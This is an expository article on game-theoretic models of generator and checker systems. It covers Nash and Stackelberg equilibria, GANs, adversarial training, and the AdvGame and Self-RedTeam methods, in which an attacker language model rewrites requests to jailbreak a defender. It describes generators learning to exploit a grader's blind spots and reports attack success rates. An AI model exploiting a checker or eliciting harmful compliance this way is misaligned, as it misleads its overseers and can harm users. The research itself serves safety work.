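# Game-theoretic models of AI reliability: equilibria between systems that generate and systems that check

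## Generators, checkers and the game theory needed to describe them

Game-theoretic models of AI reliability describe pairs of systems in which one, the generator, produces outputs and the other, the checker, accepts, rejects or scores them. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers use it to work out what behavior the two systems settle into as they adapt to each other, whether that behavior is stable, and whether the outputs the checker then accepts are correct.

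Pairs of generators and checkers are common. In a generative adversarial network, an image generator produces pictures, a classifier labels each one real or fake, and engineers train the two against each other. A language model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a second model grades them. A person or a machine writes a program, and a suite of tests runs it. The test suite is a checker even though it may be only a few hundred lines of fixed text that involve no learning.

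"Correct" means something different for each kind of output. A solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input, including those no test covers. A generated picture has no right answer, so the most one can require is that it resemble real pictures.

Papers also call the checker a detector, discriminator, verifier or judge, and they call the generator a prover when it both produces an output and argues for it. A system's label doesn't always match its role. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the system called the "generator" sets a threshold for accepting evidence from two searchers, so it is the checker in that exchange.

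### Why an error rate is not enough

Reliability here means the share of accepted outputs that are correct. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) defines it in much the same way for any problem-solver that may decline to answer, and distinguishes it from coverage, the share of cases the solver answers. Raising one can lower the other, so a checker that rejects nearly everything may be very reliable but almost useless.

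Two error rates describe a checker's performance on a given stream of outputs. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a share *p* of the generator's outputs is correct, Bayes' rule gives

reliability = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

In Aksu's equivalent formulation, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − r)/a. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, and half of the solutions it receives are correct. Acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 9, so reliability is 90%.

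If we now train the generator to get its solutions accepted, it earns reward for a wrong solution only when the grader misses the mistake, so its mistakes shift towards the kinds that the grader misses. If the grader ends up accepting 60% of incorrect solutions, reliability drops from 90% to 60%, even though the generator is right as often as before and the grader has not changed. Aksu's formula still holds with the new acceptance rate for incorrect solutions, but the old rate no longer applies. Aksu's derivation assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the generator's once we know whether an output is correct, and training for acceptance breaks that independence.

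A checker's false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the generator. If the checker's owner then retrains it on the new mistakes, the generator's best strategy changes again. Game theory deals with situations like this, where neither system's behaviour can be understood without considering the other's.

Two further terms describe guarantees. Completeness means that correct outputs can be presented so that the checker accepts them. Soundness means that no generator in the class considered can get an incorrect output accepted. Aksu uses both words for average rates, with "soundness" equal to 1 − a. The difference matters because a checker with no false acceptances against this year's generator may still be unsound, since soundness also covers generators that nobody has yet trained. Soundness also depends on the class, so a checker that is sound against small generators may be unsound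 against large ones.

### Players, payoffs and a small table

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is the number a player tries to maximise. In training, it is the system's reward or its negative loss. These terms don't imply that players have desires. For example, a test suite can be a player if its owner revises it in response to the programs it tests.

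The model that writes mathematics solutions (the generator) can solve the problem, which takes computation, or guess, which takes none. The grader (the checker) can inspect the solution, which takes computation, or accept it without inspection. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that solving always gives a correct answer, guessing always gives an incorrect one, and inspection never errs. The generator gains 3 if the checker accepts its answer and loses 1 if it solves the problem. The checker gains 2 for accepting a correct solution, loses 4 for accepting an incorrect one, gets 0 for a rejection, and loses 1 whenever it inspects. In each cell, the generator's payoff comes first.

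| | Checker inspects | Checker skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator solves** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Generator guesses** | 0, −1 | 3, −4 |

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy picks at random with set probabilities, such as inspecting each solution with probability 1/3. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. For example, if the checker always skips, the generator's best response is to guess, which gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

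Games differ in how far the players' payoffs conflict. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a common-interest game, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. The table above shows a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests agree in some outcomes and conflict in others. Both players do better when the generator solves and the checker skips than when the generator guesses and the checker inspects. But if the generator guesses, it does better when the checker skips, while the checker does better by inspecting.

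### Finding the equilibrium by hand

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. No cell of the table qualifies. If the checker skips, the generator does best to guess, and if the generator guesses, the checker does best to inspect. If the checker inspects, the generator does best to solve, and if the generator solves, the checker does best to skip. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed.

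*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the rule for finding an equilibrium. A set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is among that player's best actions against the others' strategies. In equilibrium, a player who mixes two actions must therefore get the same payoff from both.

Let the generator solve with probability p. Inspecting gives the checker p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and skipping gives it 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4. These are equal when p = 3/4. Let the checker inspect with probability q. Solving gives the generator 2 whatever the checker does, and guessing gives it 3(1 − q), so the two are equal when q = 1/3. The generator solves three problems in four, the checker inspects one solution in three, and this is the table's only equilibrium. (Note that each player's probabilities come out of the other player's payoffs, which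 surprises most people the first time. Raising the checker's cost of inspection changes how often the generator solves, and leaves the inspection rate alone.)

At this equilibrium, the checker accepts all the correct solutions, which are 3/4 of the total, and the incorrect ones it doesn't inspect, which are 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 of the total. Reliability is (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/6) = 9/11, or about 82%. Although inspection is always accurate, the false acceptance rate is 2/3 because the checker doesn't inspect two-thirds of the incorrect solutions.

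A player's exploitability is how much it could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. For example, in the cell where the generator solves and the checker skips, the generator could gain 1 by guessing instead. At an equilibrium, exploitability is zero for both players.

### The minimax theorem and the order of moves

Zero-sum games have a stronger theory, which began with John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem applies to two players with finitely many pure strategies each, payoffs that sum to zero, and freedom to mix. Write u(g, c) for the generator's expected payoff when the generator uses mixed strategy g and the checker uses c. Then

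max over g of [min over c of u(g, c)] = min over c of [max over g of u(g, c)].

The left side is the most the generator can guarantee itself, whatever the checker does. The right side is the lowest level to which the checker can hold the generator. The two sides are equal, and the amount they share is the value of the game. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that games whose payoffs sum to a constant other than zero are effectively equivalent to zero-sum games.

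Suppose an analyst treated the generator and the checker as pure opponents by replacing each of the checker's payoffs with the negative of the generator's. The generator can guarantee itself 2 by always solving, and the checker can hold it to 2 by inspecting at least a third of the time, so the value of the game is 2. The generator always solves at equilibrium, which gives a predicted reliability of 100%, compared with 82% under the real payoffs. The predictions differ because the zero-sum version leaves out what the checker loses by inspecting, which was its reason to skip inspections.

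The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating the follower's best response. Conitzer stresses that the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment and that the follower must see it before moving. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower knows the probability of each action but not which one was drawn. For example, a generator might know that the checker inspects one solution in three without knowing which.

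If the checker moves first and commits to inspecting one third of the time, solving and guessing give the generator the same payoff. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) gives the usual definition, called strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which breaks such ties in favour of the leader, here the checker, so the generator always solves. If the checker could not rely on this tie-breaking, it would inspect slightly more often. The checker's payoff rises from 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium to 5/3, and reliability rises to 100%. The commitment must be binding, because the checker would do better to skip inspection against a generator that always solves.

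If the generator leads instead, with the same payoffs, it commits to solving exactly three problems in four, the checker skips every inspection, and reliability is 75%. Who leads makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games because, as Conitzer shows, the mixed strategies a leader should commit to are the same as its Nash equilibrium strategies.

### Existence, learning and correctness

People often confuse three questions about a generator and a checker: whether an equilibrium exists, whether learning reaches it, and whether the outputs accepted there are correct. An equilibrium may exist that learning never reaches, and even when learning does reach one, the accepted outputs may be wrong.

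Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, which may be mixed. The proof defines a rule that moves each player's probabilities towards actions that do better than the player's current mix. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged, and Nash shows that these combinations are exactly the equilibria. The theorem does not assume opposed payoffs, but it guarantees less than the minimax theorem. A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and finding one can be hard. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time, but Conitzer reports no known polynomial-time method for two-player games in general.

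Neural networks don't meet the finiteness condition if we treat their weights as real numbers, because each network then has infinitely many pure strategies. Later theorems cover infinite strategy sets when the sets are compact (closed and bounded, for lists of real numbers) and the payoffs are continuous. The equilibrium may still be mixed, which here means a probability distribution over whole networks, while a training run usually produces only one network.

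Two systems that learn from each other's actions may never settle at an equilibrium. If the generator and checker in the small table take turns, each switching to its best response to the other's latest action, they cycle. When the checker skips, the generator switches to guessing, the checker then inspects, the generator solves, and the checker goes back to skipping. They never reach the equilibrium probabilities of three quarters and one third. Other learning rules do better on this table, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no deterministic, continuous rule that stays put at every Nash equilibrium works on every game. The proof uses a two-player game from earlier papers, with three actions for each player, in which every such rule fails to converge to the equilibria from some starting points.

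Their counterexample is a special case because its equilibria form a closed loop. For games without such degeneracies, they construct a convergent rule, but it has to compute an equilibrium first and then move toward it. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness, and most neural network training draws its examples at random. It therefore rules out a general convergence guarantee for deterministic learning but gives little information about any particular training run.

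A pair that starts at an equilibrium may still leave it. A stable equilibrium is one to which the learning process returns after a small disturbance. In one of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if each picks its first action and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance that one player will pick its first action, the other does better to switch.

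Correctness is not part of the definition of equilibrium and matters only through the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, 18% of accepted solutions are wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* describes a more extreme case, in a game that rewards a language model's generator and discriminator for agreeing with each other. Without a penalty for departing from their initial beliefs, the two could agree that Barack Obama was born in Delhi and still be rewarded.

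Other payoffs are designed to tie equilibrium to correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a game between a verifier and two translators. One translator writes a convincing proof of a solver's answer, and the other writes a convincing proof of an incorrect answer. When the verifier leads, equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness, soundness and a faithful rendering of the solver's answer. The theorem does not address whether training reaches that equilibrium.

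## Writing down the payoffs and testing whether they are opposed

When we replaced the checker's payoffs in the solving-and-guessing table with the negative of the generator's, the predicted reliability rose from 82% to 100%. An analyst can catch this kind of mistake before looking for an equilibrium by listing every outcome, writing down what each player gets from it, and testing whether the two payoffs always add up to the same number.

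### The accept-or-reject table

The simplest list of payoffs covers four outcomes, because an output is correct or incorrect and the checker accepts or rejects it. Suppose the generator gets 1 if the checker accepts, the checker gets 1 if its verdict is right, and each gets 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Generator | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
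| Incorrect, accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the output is incorrect, the two payoffs sum to 1 whatever the verdict, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If the output is correct, both players get 1 from acceptance and 0 from rejection, so both prefer acceptance. The game is therefore mixed-motive, even before we subtract anything for the effort of checking.

The generator gets the same payoff for any accepted output, but correct outputs can still have a higher average payoff if the checker accepts them more often. The average payoff is 1 − r for a correct output and a for an incorrect one, where r is the checker's false rejection rate and a is its false acceptance rate. With the grader that accepted 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the difference is 0.8, so the generator does better to be correct unless the extra effort reduces its payoff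 by more than that. Once the grader accepts 60% of incorrect solutions, the difference falls to 0.3.

We can force this table into a zero-sum game in two ways, and both distort it. If we keep the generator's payoffs and give the checker the opposite, the checker does best by rejecting everything. If we keep the checker's payoffs and give the generator the opposite, the generator earns as much when the checker rejects a correct answer as when it accepts an incorrect one, so the generator could earn reward by making correct work look wrong.

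### The constant-sum test

Adding the players' payoffs together can mislead because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change that player's best responses. Suppose that accepting an incorrect output gives the generator 1 and the checker −10, while rejecting it gives both players 0. The sums are −9 and 0, but if we divide the checker's payoffs by 10, both sums are 0. The players are therefore pure opponents, and the original sums differed only because of the choice of units.

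We can plot each outcome as a point, with the generator's payoff on the horizontal axis and the checker's on the vertical. Some positive rescaling makes the payoffs sum to a constant exactly when all the points lie on one downward-sloping straight line. The four outcomes of the accept-or-reject table are the corners of a square, so no positive rescaling can make that game zero-sum.

A game that fails this test may still have the same Nash equilibria as some zero-sum game, because a player's best responses don't change if we add to its payoff an amount that depends only on the other player's action. For example, we could change the generator's payoffs in the solving-and-guessing table to 8 for solving when the checker inspects, 5 for solving when it skips, 0 for guessing when it inspects and 9 for guessing when it skips, and make the checker's payoffs the negatives of these. At equilibrium,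 the generator still solves three problems in four and the checker still inspects one solution in three. But the new numbers no longer measure what each outcome is worth to its player, so using them to work out who gains by moving first gives wrong answers.

### What is lost outside zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so we can speak of the value of the game. Other games may have no single value. Suppose a generator has a correct solution and can write it as a formal proof or in ordinary prose, while its checker can be built to read only one of these. Both players get 2 if they both use formal proofs, 1 if they both use prose, and 0 if they differ, because the checker rejects what it can't read. Both using formal proofs is an equilibrium, and so is both using prose, but the payoffs differ.

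Equilibria of zero-sum games are also interchangeable. If two teams train generator-checker pairs to different equilibria of the same game, one team's generator and the other team's checker are also in equilibrium. This fails in the proof-format game, where a generator that writes formal proofs and a checker that reads prose both get 0.

In a zero-sum game, the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, called the minimax strategy, is also an equilibrium strategy, so an engineer can reach an equilibrium by preparing for the worst possible opponent. This doesn't work in the solving-and-guessing game, which isn't zero-sum. The generator's safest strategy is to always solve, and the checker's is to always inspect, which limits its loss to 1. If both play safe, the checker gets 1 but could get 2 by skipping inspection, so the pair isn't an equilibrium.

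Each player's worst-case guarantee still holds, because it depends only on that player's own payoffs. An owner who can't tolerate a single bad acceptance may still choose to inspect everything. But the minimax calculation no longer predicts what two adapting systems will do.

### Opposed aims with different training losses

In adversarial training of image classifiers, an attacker (the generator) makes small changes to an image, within a fixed limit, and a classifier (the checker) tries to label the changed image correctly. This looks like a clear zero-sum game. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) start from exactly opposed payoffs but argue that the two players should train on different objectives.

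The starting payoff is the classification error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because the error jumps between two values, gradient-based training can't use it directly. Engineers substitute a smooth "surrogate" loss, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is never smaller than the error.

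The loss is an upper bound on the classifier's error, so the classifier can limit its error by lowering the loss. Raising the loss helps the attacker much less, because the error doesn't necessarily rise with it. The usual robustness guarantee therefore fails. The attacker may find the image with the highest possible loss and still not find one that the classifier gets wrong, and training on such images won't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

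A ten-class version of an example from the paper shows this. Suppose that for one altered image, the classifier gives a probability of 11% to the correct class, 9% to another and 10% to each of the remaining eight. The label is still right, but the loss is about 3.2. For a second altered image, it gives 49% to the correct class and 51% to a wrong one, so the label is wrong but the loss is only about 1.03. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first image, even though only the second causes an error.

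Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, over all permitted changes and all wrong classes. If the largest margin is positive, a wrong class outscores the correct one, so the attacker has caused an error and can't do any better. If it is negative, no permitted change can cause an error. In both cases, the change with the largest margin also maximises the classification error. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient search on a neural network doesn't guarantee.

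The resulting algorithm, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. In the training version, the classifier then takes a step to reduce its cross-entropy loss on that image. The attacker's margin and the classifier's loss don't sum to a constant, although the aims behind them are opposed. An analyst should therefore apply the constant-sum test to the training losses as well as to the payoffs that the owners care about. (Generative adversarial networks often have a similar mismatch, because engineers train the generator on a "non-saturating" loss that isn't the negative of the discriminator's.)

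The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under standard adversarial training with ten attack steps, accuracy on attacked test images was 45.9% at the best checkpoint and 39.5% at the end of training, a decline called robust overfitting. With ten-step BETA, the figures were 45.2% and 45.0%. The two methods' best checkpoints were about equally robust, so BETA's main benefit was that accuracy barely fell afterward.

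BETA training is also much slower, because with ten classes it runs nine searches per image. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the extra searching. The evidence is stronger for using BETA to test finished classifiers. On nine leading robust models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster on average.

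### Rewarding an attacker for gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to zero-sum payoffs for a different reason. Their method, AdvGame, trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request, and a defender responds. The defender should answer benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information, so it acts as a checker of requests. A third model judges the defender's responses.

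If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker gains from anything that makes the defender's response bad. Gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good deflection, so the attacker earns reward by causing it. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training won't get close to the equilibrium and the defender won't become robust.

Swapping the two goals changes the payoffs. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, and gets no reward for gibberish. The table below simplifies the rewards to 1 and 0, with the opposed reward written as 1 minus the defender's payoff.

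| Request and response | Defender | Attacker, opposed reward | Attacker, swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, complies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, deflects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign, complies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, deflects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign, gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this simplified version, the defender's and attacker's payoffs under the swapped reward sum to 1 after every outcome except gibberish, when they sum to 0, so the game is not constant-sum. An analyst who listed only compliance and deflection would see no difference between the two rewards.

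The actual rewards are more complicated. The judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues assume that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between their underlying rewards. A rewritten request that changes the original meaning can't win against one that keeps it.

They also argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Each player pays a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving its output probabilities away from those of its starting model. An equilibrium under such penalties is called a regularised equilibrium. The argument treats each model as a table in which every response to every prompt has its own freely adjustable probability. For a single prompt, the expected reward is then linear in the probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex, so the defender has one best set of probabilities:

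best probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β).

With β = 0.1, the value used in training, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises to about 2.7 times its starting value. The defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt, so we can work out the defender's whole strategy without knowing the attacker's. Given that strategy, the attacker's problem also has a single solution.

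Training a neural network on one prompt also changes its responses to others, so its responses can't be set independently, as a table's entries can. The equilibrium defender's response can also depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, while the trained defender receives only the rewritten version. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a benign request, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, and the argument fails. The argument also gives no reason to prefer the swapped reward, because the same steps work if the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

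### A safety theorem for the zero-sum version

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem to argue for zero-sum payoffs. In Self-RedTeam, the paper's method, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, and the attacker's reward is the negative of this. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds to every prompt in a way the reward model judges safe.

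The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt leads to an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must be −1. But the defender could refuse everything, and the proof assumes that a bare refusal earns zero reward because it is safe but unhelpful. Refusing would therefore raise the defender's payoff, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium. Without the assumption about refusals, the proof can fail. If a refusal also earned −1, for example, the defender would gain nothing by switching.

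The proof depends more on the safe fallback than on the zero-sum payoffs. It also works without zero-sum payoffs if the attacker's reward is highest for unsafe responses and lower for everything else. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. If the defender samples its responses, as language models usually do, the same steps show only that its average reward on each prompt is at least zero, so it could still occasionally give an unsafe response.

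Liu and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. They also add rewards, outside the zero-sum payoff, for correct formatting and for keeping the original meaning of a request. They interpret these additions as approximate constraints on what each player may do. Under one constraint, the defender must not refuse benign requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy that the proof relies on. Replacing that strategy with one that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely would repair the proof, provided the defender could tell which requests are harmful.

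The gibberish objection is also weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual rewards than against a simple reversal of AdvGame's. Self-RedTeam gives the defender one reward for a harmless response and another for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and it reverses both for the attacker. Suppose the defender gets 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. After a harmful request, gibberish gives the attacker 0, compared with 2 for a harmful answer. After a benign request, it gives the attacker −2, the lowest possible payoff. The payoffs are still exactly opposed, but the attacker has little reason to cause gibberish.

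### What the two methods achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts, left the rate at 50.5%, which suggests that training against an attacker that keeps adapting helps. The trained model still answered 96.9% of benign prompts written to resemble attacks, down from 99.2%. Its 37.2% failure rate is far above the zero that the theorem implies at equilibrium.

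The game's rewards don't measure the quality of conversation, so Liu and colleagues also trained the model on its own earlier answers to protect it. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without this extra training and was 38.1% with it. A version that didn't write out hidden reasoning before answering scored 37.7% without the extra training, so the payoffs alone probably don't explain the drop.

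Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, HarmBench is another collection of adversarial prompts, and Arena-Hard scores general helpfulness. The GRPO version of AdvGame trains on individual scores, as Self-RedTeam does, while the main version trains on comparisons between pairs of responses.

| Model | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard score |
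|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, GRPO version | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |

The main version was much safer than Self-RedTeam and also more useful on Arena-Hard. Three attacks that adapt to the model under test succeeded against it 7% to 25% of the time, compared with 45% to 62% against the original. The results were less favourable on Llama 3.1 8B, where harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues put this down to a weaker attacker, which produced too few difficult benign requests for the defender to learn from.

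It is harder to say how much of AdvGame's advantage comes from its payoffs, because Self-RedTeam also differs in using one model for both roles, a different judge and a different training method. The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, though it still uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It did only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, but the gap on WildJailbreak was larger.

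Other design choices also had large effects. The main version generates its training text from a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, which is worse than Self-RedTeam. When they kept the averaging but stopped training the attacker to succeed, the rate rose only to 5.1%, though on WildJailbreak it roughly doubled, to 16.6%. They report no run that reverses only the defender's reward, so the gibberish argument remains untested.

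## Games in which the generator wins by being indistinguishable

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator earns reward for outputs that the checker can't tell apart from real examples, whereas the attackers in AdvGame and Self-RedTeam earn reward for causing particular failures, such as unsafe answers. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN as a zero-sum game, and it is the standard model of a generator and a checker as pure opponents.

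### The original game and its equilibrium

The generator turns random noise into an output, such as a picture. The checker receives either a real example from the reference data or a generated one, and it gives a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The checker's payoff is

V = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated examples,

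and the generator's payoff is −V. Training alternates between steps that raise V by changing the checker's weights and steps that lower V by changing the generator's.

We can find the checker's best response by fixing the generator. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the reference data and p_g(x) its probability under the generator. For each x, the checker chooses y = D(x) to maximise p_data(x) log y + p_g(x) log(1 − y). The derivative is zero when p_data(x)/y = p_g(x)/(1 − y), which gives

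D*(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_g(x)].

Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs. The generator's pictures are just as realistic, but 80% of them show cats. The best checker gives each cat picture a 0.5/1.3 = 38% chance of being real and each dog picture a 0.5/0.7 = 71% chance.

Substituting D* into the payoff gives V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, V is about −1.29. The generator can reduce it to −log 4, or about −1.39, only by producing cats and dogs equally often. D* is then 1/2 for every picture, so the checker does no better than chance.

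It is a Nash equilibrium for the generator to match the data distribution and the checker to output D = 1/2 everywhere. When the two distributions match, no checker does better than D = 1/2. When D is 1/2 everywhere, V is −log 4 whatever the generator produces, so the generator can't gain by changing. The order of moves doesn't matter. For games with finitely many possible outputs, *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that a checker that commits first should also choose 1/2 everywhere, because the generator would otherwise produce only the outputs it scored highest.

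At this equilibrium, the generator is excellent, but the checker gives every output the same score, so an engineer can't use it to filter the generator's outputs after training.

### The non-saturating loss

Early in training, the checker easily recognises generated pictures, so D is close to 0 for them. The generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), but its gradient almost vanishes when D is this small. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D instead. If the checker computes D by applying the logistic function to a raw score, the gradient with respect to that score has size D under the original loss and 1 − D under the new one. At D = 0.01, the new gradient is 99 times as large.

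Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this the non-saturating game and notes that it is no longer zero-sum. The constant-sum test from the previous section confirms this. The table shows the payoffs for one generated picture, omitting the part of the checker's payoff that comes from real pictures.

| D for the generated picture | Generator: log D | Checker: log(1 − D) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
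| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.41 |

The three pairs of payoffs don't lie on a straight line, so no rescaling makes them sum to a constant.

Switching to the non-saturating loss makes little difference to the equilibrium if the generator can produce any distribution. Both losses favour outputs with the highest D and leave the generator indifferent when D is 1/2 everywhere. But the losses can rank options differently when a limited generator has to choose between imperfect ones. Suppose one setting of its weights produces only pictures with D = 0.4, while another produces half its pictures with D = 0.05 and half with D = 0.7. The original loss favours the second setting because it heavily rewards the few convincing pictures, while the non-saturating loss favours the first because it heavily penalises the obvious fakes. An analysis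 of the original game may therefore give the wrong prediction for a GAN trained with the non-saturating loss.

*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) keeps both the strong gradient and the zero-sum game by changing the checker's payoff too. The checker receives the average of log D on real examples minus the average of log D on generated ones, and the generator receives the negative of that amount.

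### When no equilibrium exists

The equilibrium at D = 1/2 requires a generator that can match the reference data exactly. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) observes that a generator able to match a finite training set would be copying it. Successful GANs usually restrict the generator in ways that prevent this, so the standard existence result doesn't apply to them.

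Their main theorem gives a case with no equilibrium at all. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance σ²I, where σ > 1, so they have the same spread σ in every direction. The generator is linear, G(z) = Wz + u, and its noise z is normal with spread 1. A constraint keeps the largest singular value of W at or below 1, so the generator can't stretch the noise and its outputs are always less spread out than the data. Under these conditions, none of the following games has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies:

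- the original GAN and a family of related games called f-GANs, if the checker can be any function, the data and noise have the same dimension, and t²f″(t) never decreases, where f is the function that defines the game;
- the second-order Wasserstein GAN, whose payoff comes from the squared distance needed to move one distribution onto the other, if the checker can be any function in the class that this distance requires (the "c-concave" functions);
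- the first-order Wasserstein GAN, in which the checker's score can't change faster than its input, if the data and noise are one-dimensional.

The original GAN shows why, even in one dimension. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator produces a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and can change only its mean. If that mean is 0, real examples are much more common than generated ones far from zero, so the best checker gives D = 0.33 at x = 0 but D = 0.94 at x = 3. If the checker stays fixed, the generator gains by moving its mean to 3, and gains more by moving it further. The same happens wherever the generator starts, because the data have wider tails. There is therefore no pair of strategies in which each side is playing its best response to the other.

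An equilibrium can exist even when the generator doesn't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that both Wasserstein games have one if the data have spread below 1 and W can't shrink the noise, so that the generator's outputs are too spread out.

They also trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the checker and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments the generator's payoff improved rapidly, so none of the generator-checker pairs was at a Nash equilibrium. The generator's pictures also got much worse, which shows that the frozen checkers were exploitable, although they had helped to train good generators when they could still adapt.

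Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker equilibrium that lets the checker respond, within limits, when the generator changes. They replace V with

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2) × ‖D′ − D‖²].

The checker can move from D to a better D′, but a penalty for the distance, weighted by λ, is subtracted from its payoff. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with this new payoff. As λ grows without limit, the checker becomes unable to move, and the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0, the checker adjusts freely, and the result is the solution in which the generator leads and the checker follows.

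For the second-order Wasserstein GAN, they prove that if the set of best checkers is convex, the generator closest to the data and its best checker form a proximal equilibrium for a suitable λ. They measure the distance between two checkers by how much their slopes differ on real data. A similar theorem covers the first-order version under further conditions. When they repeated the frozen-checker experiment with λ = 0.1, the digits and faces kept their quality.

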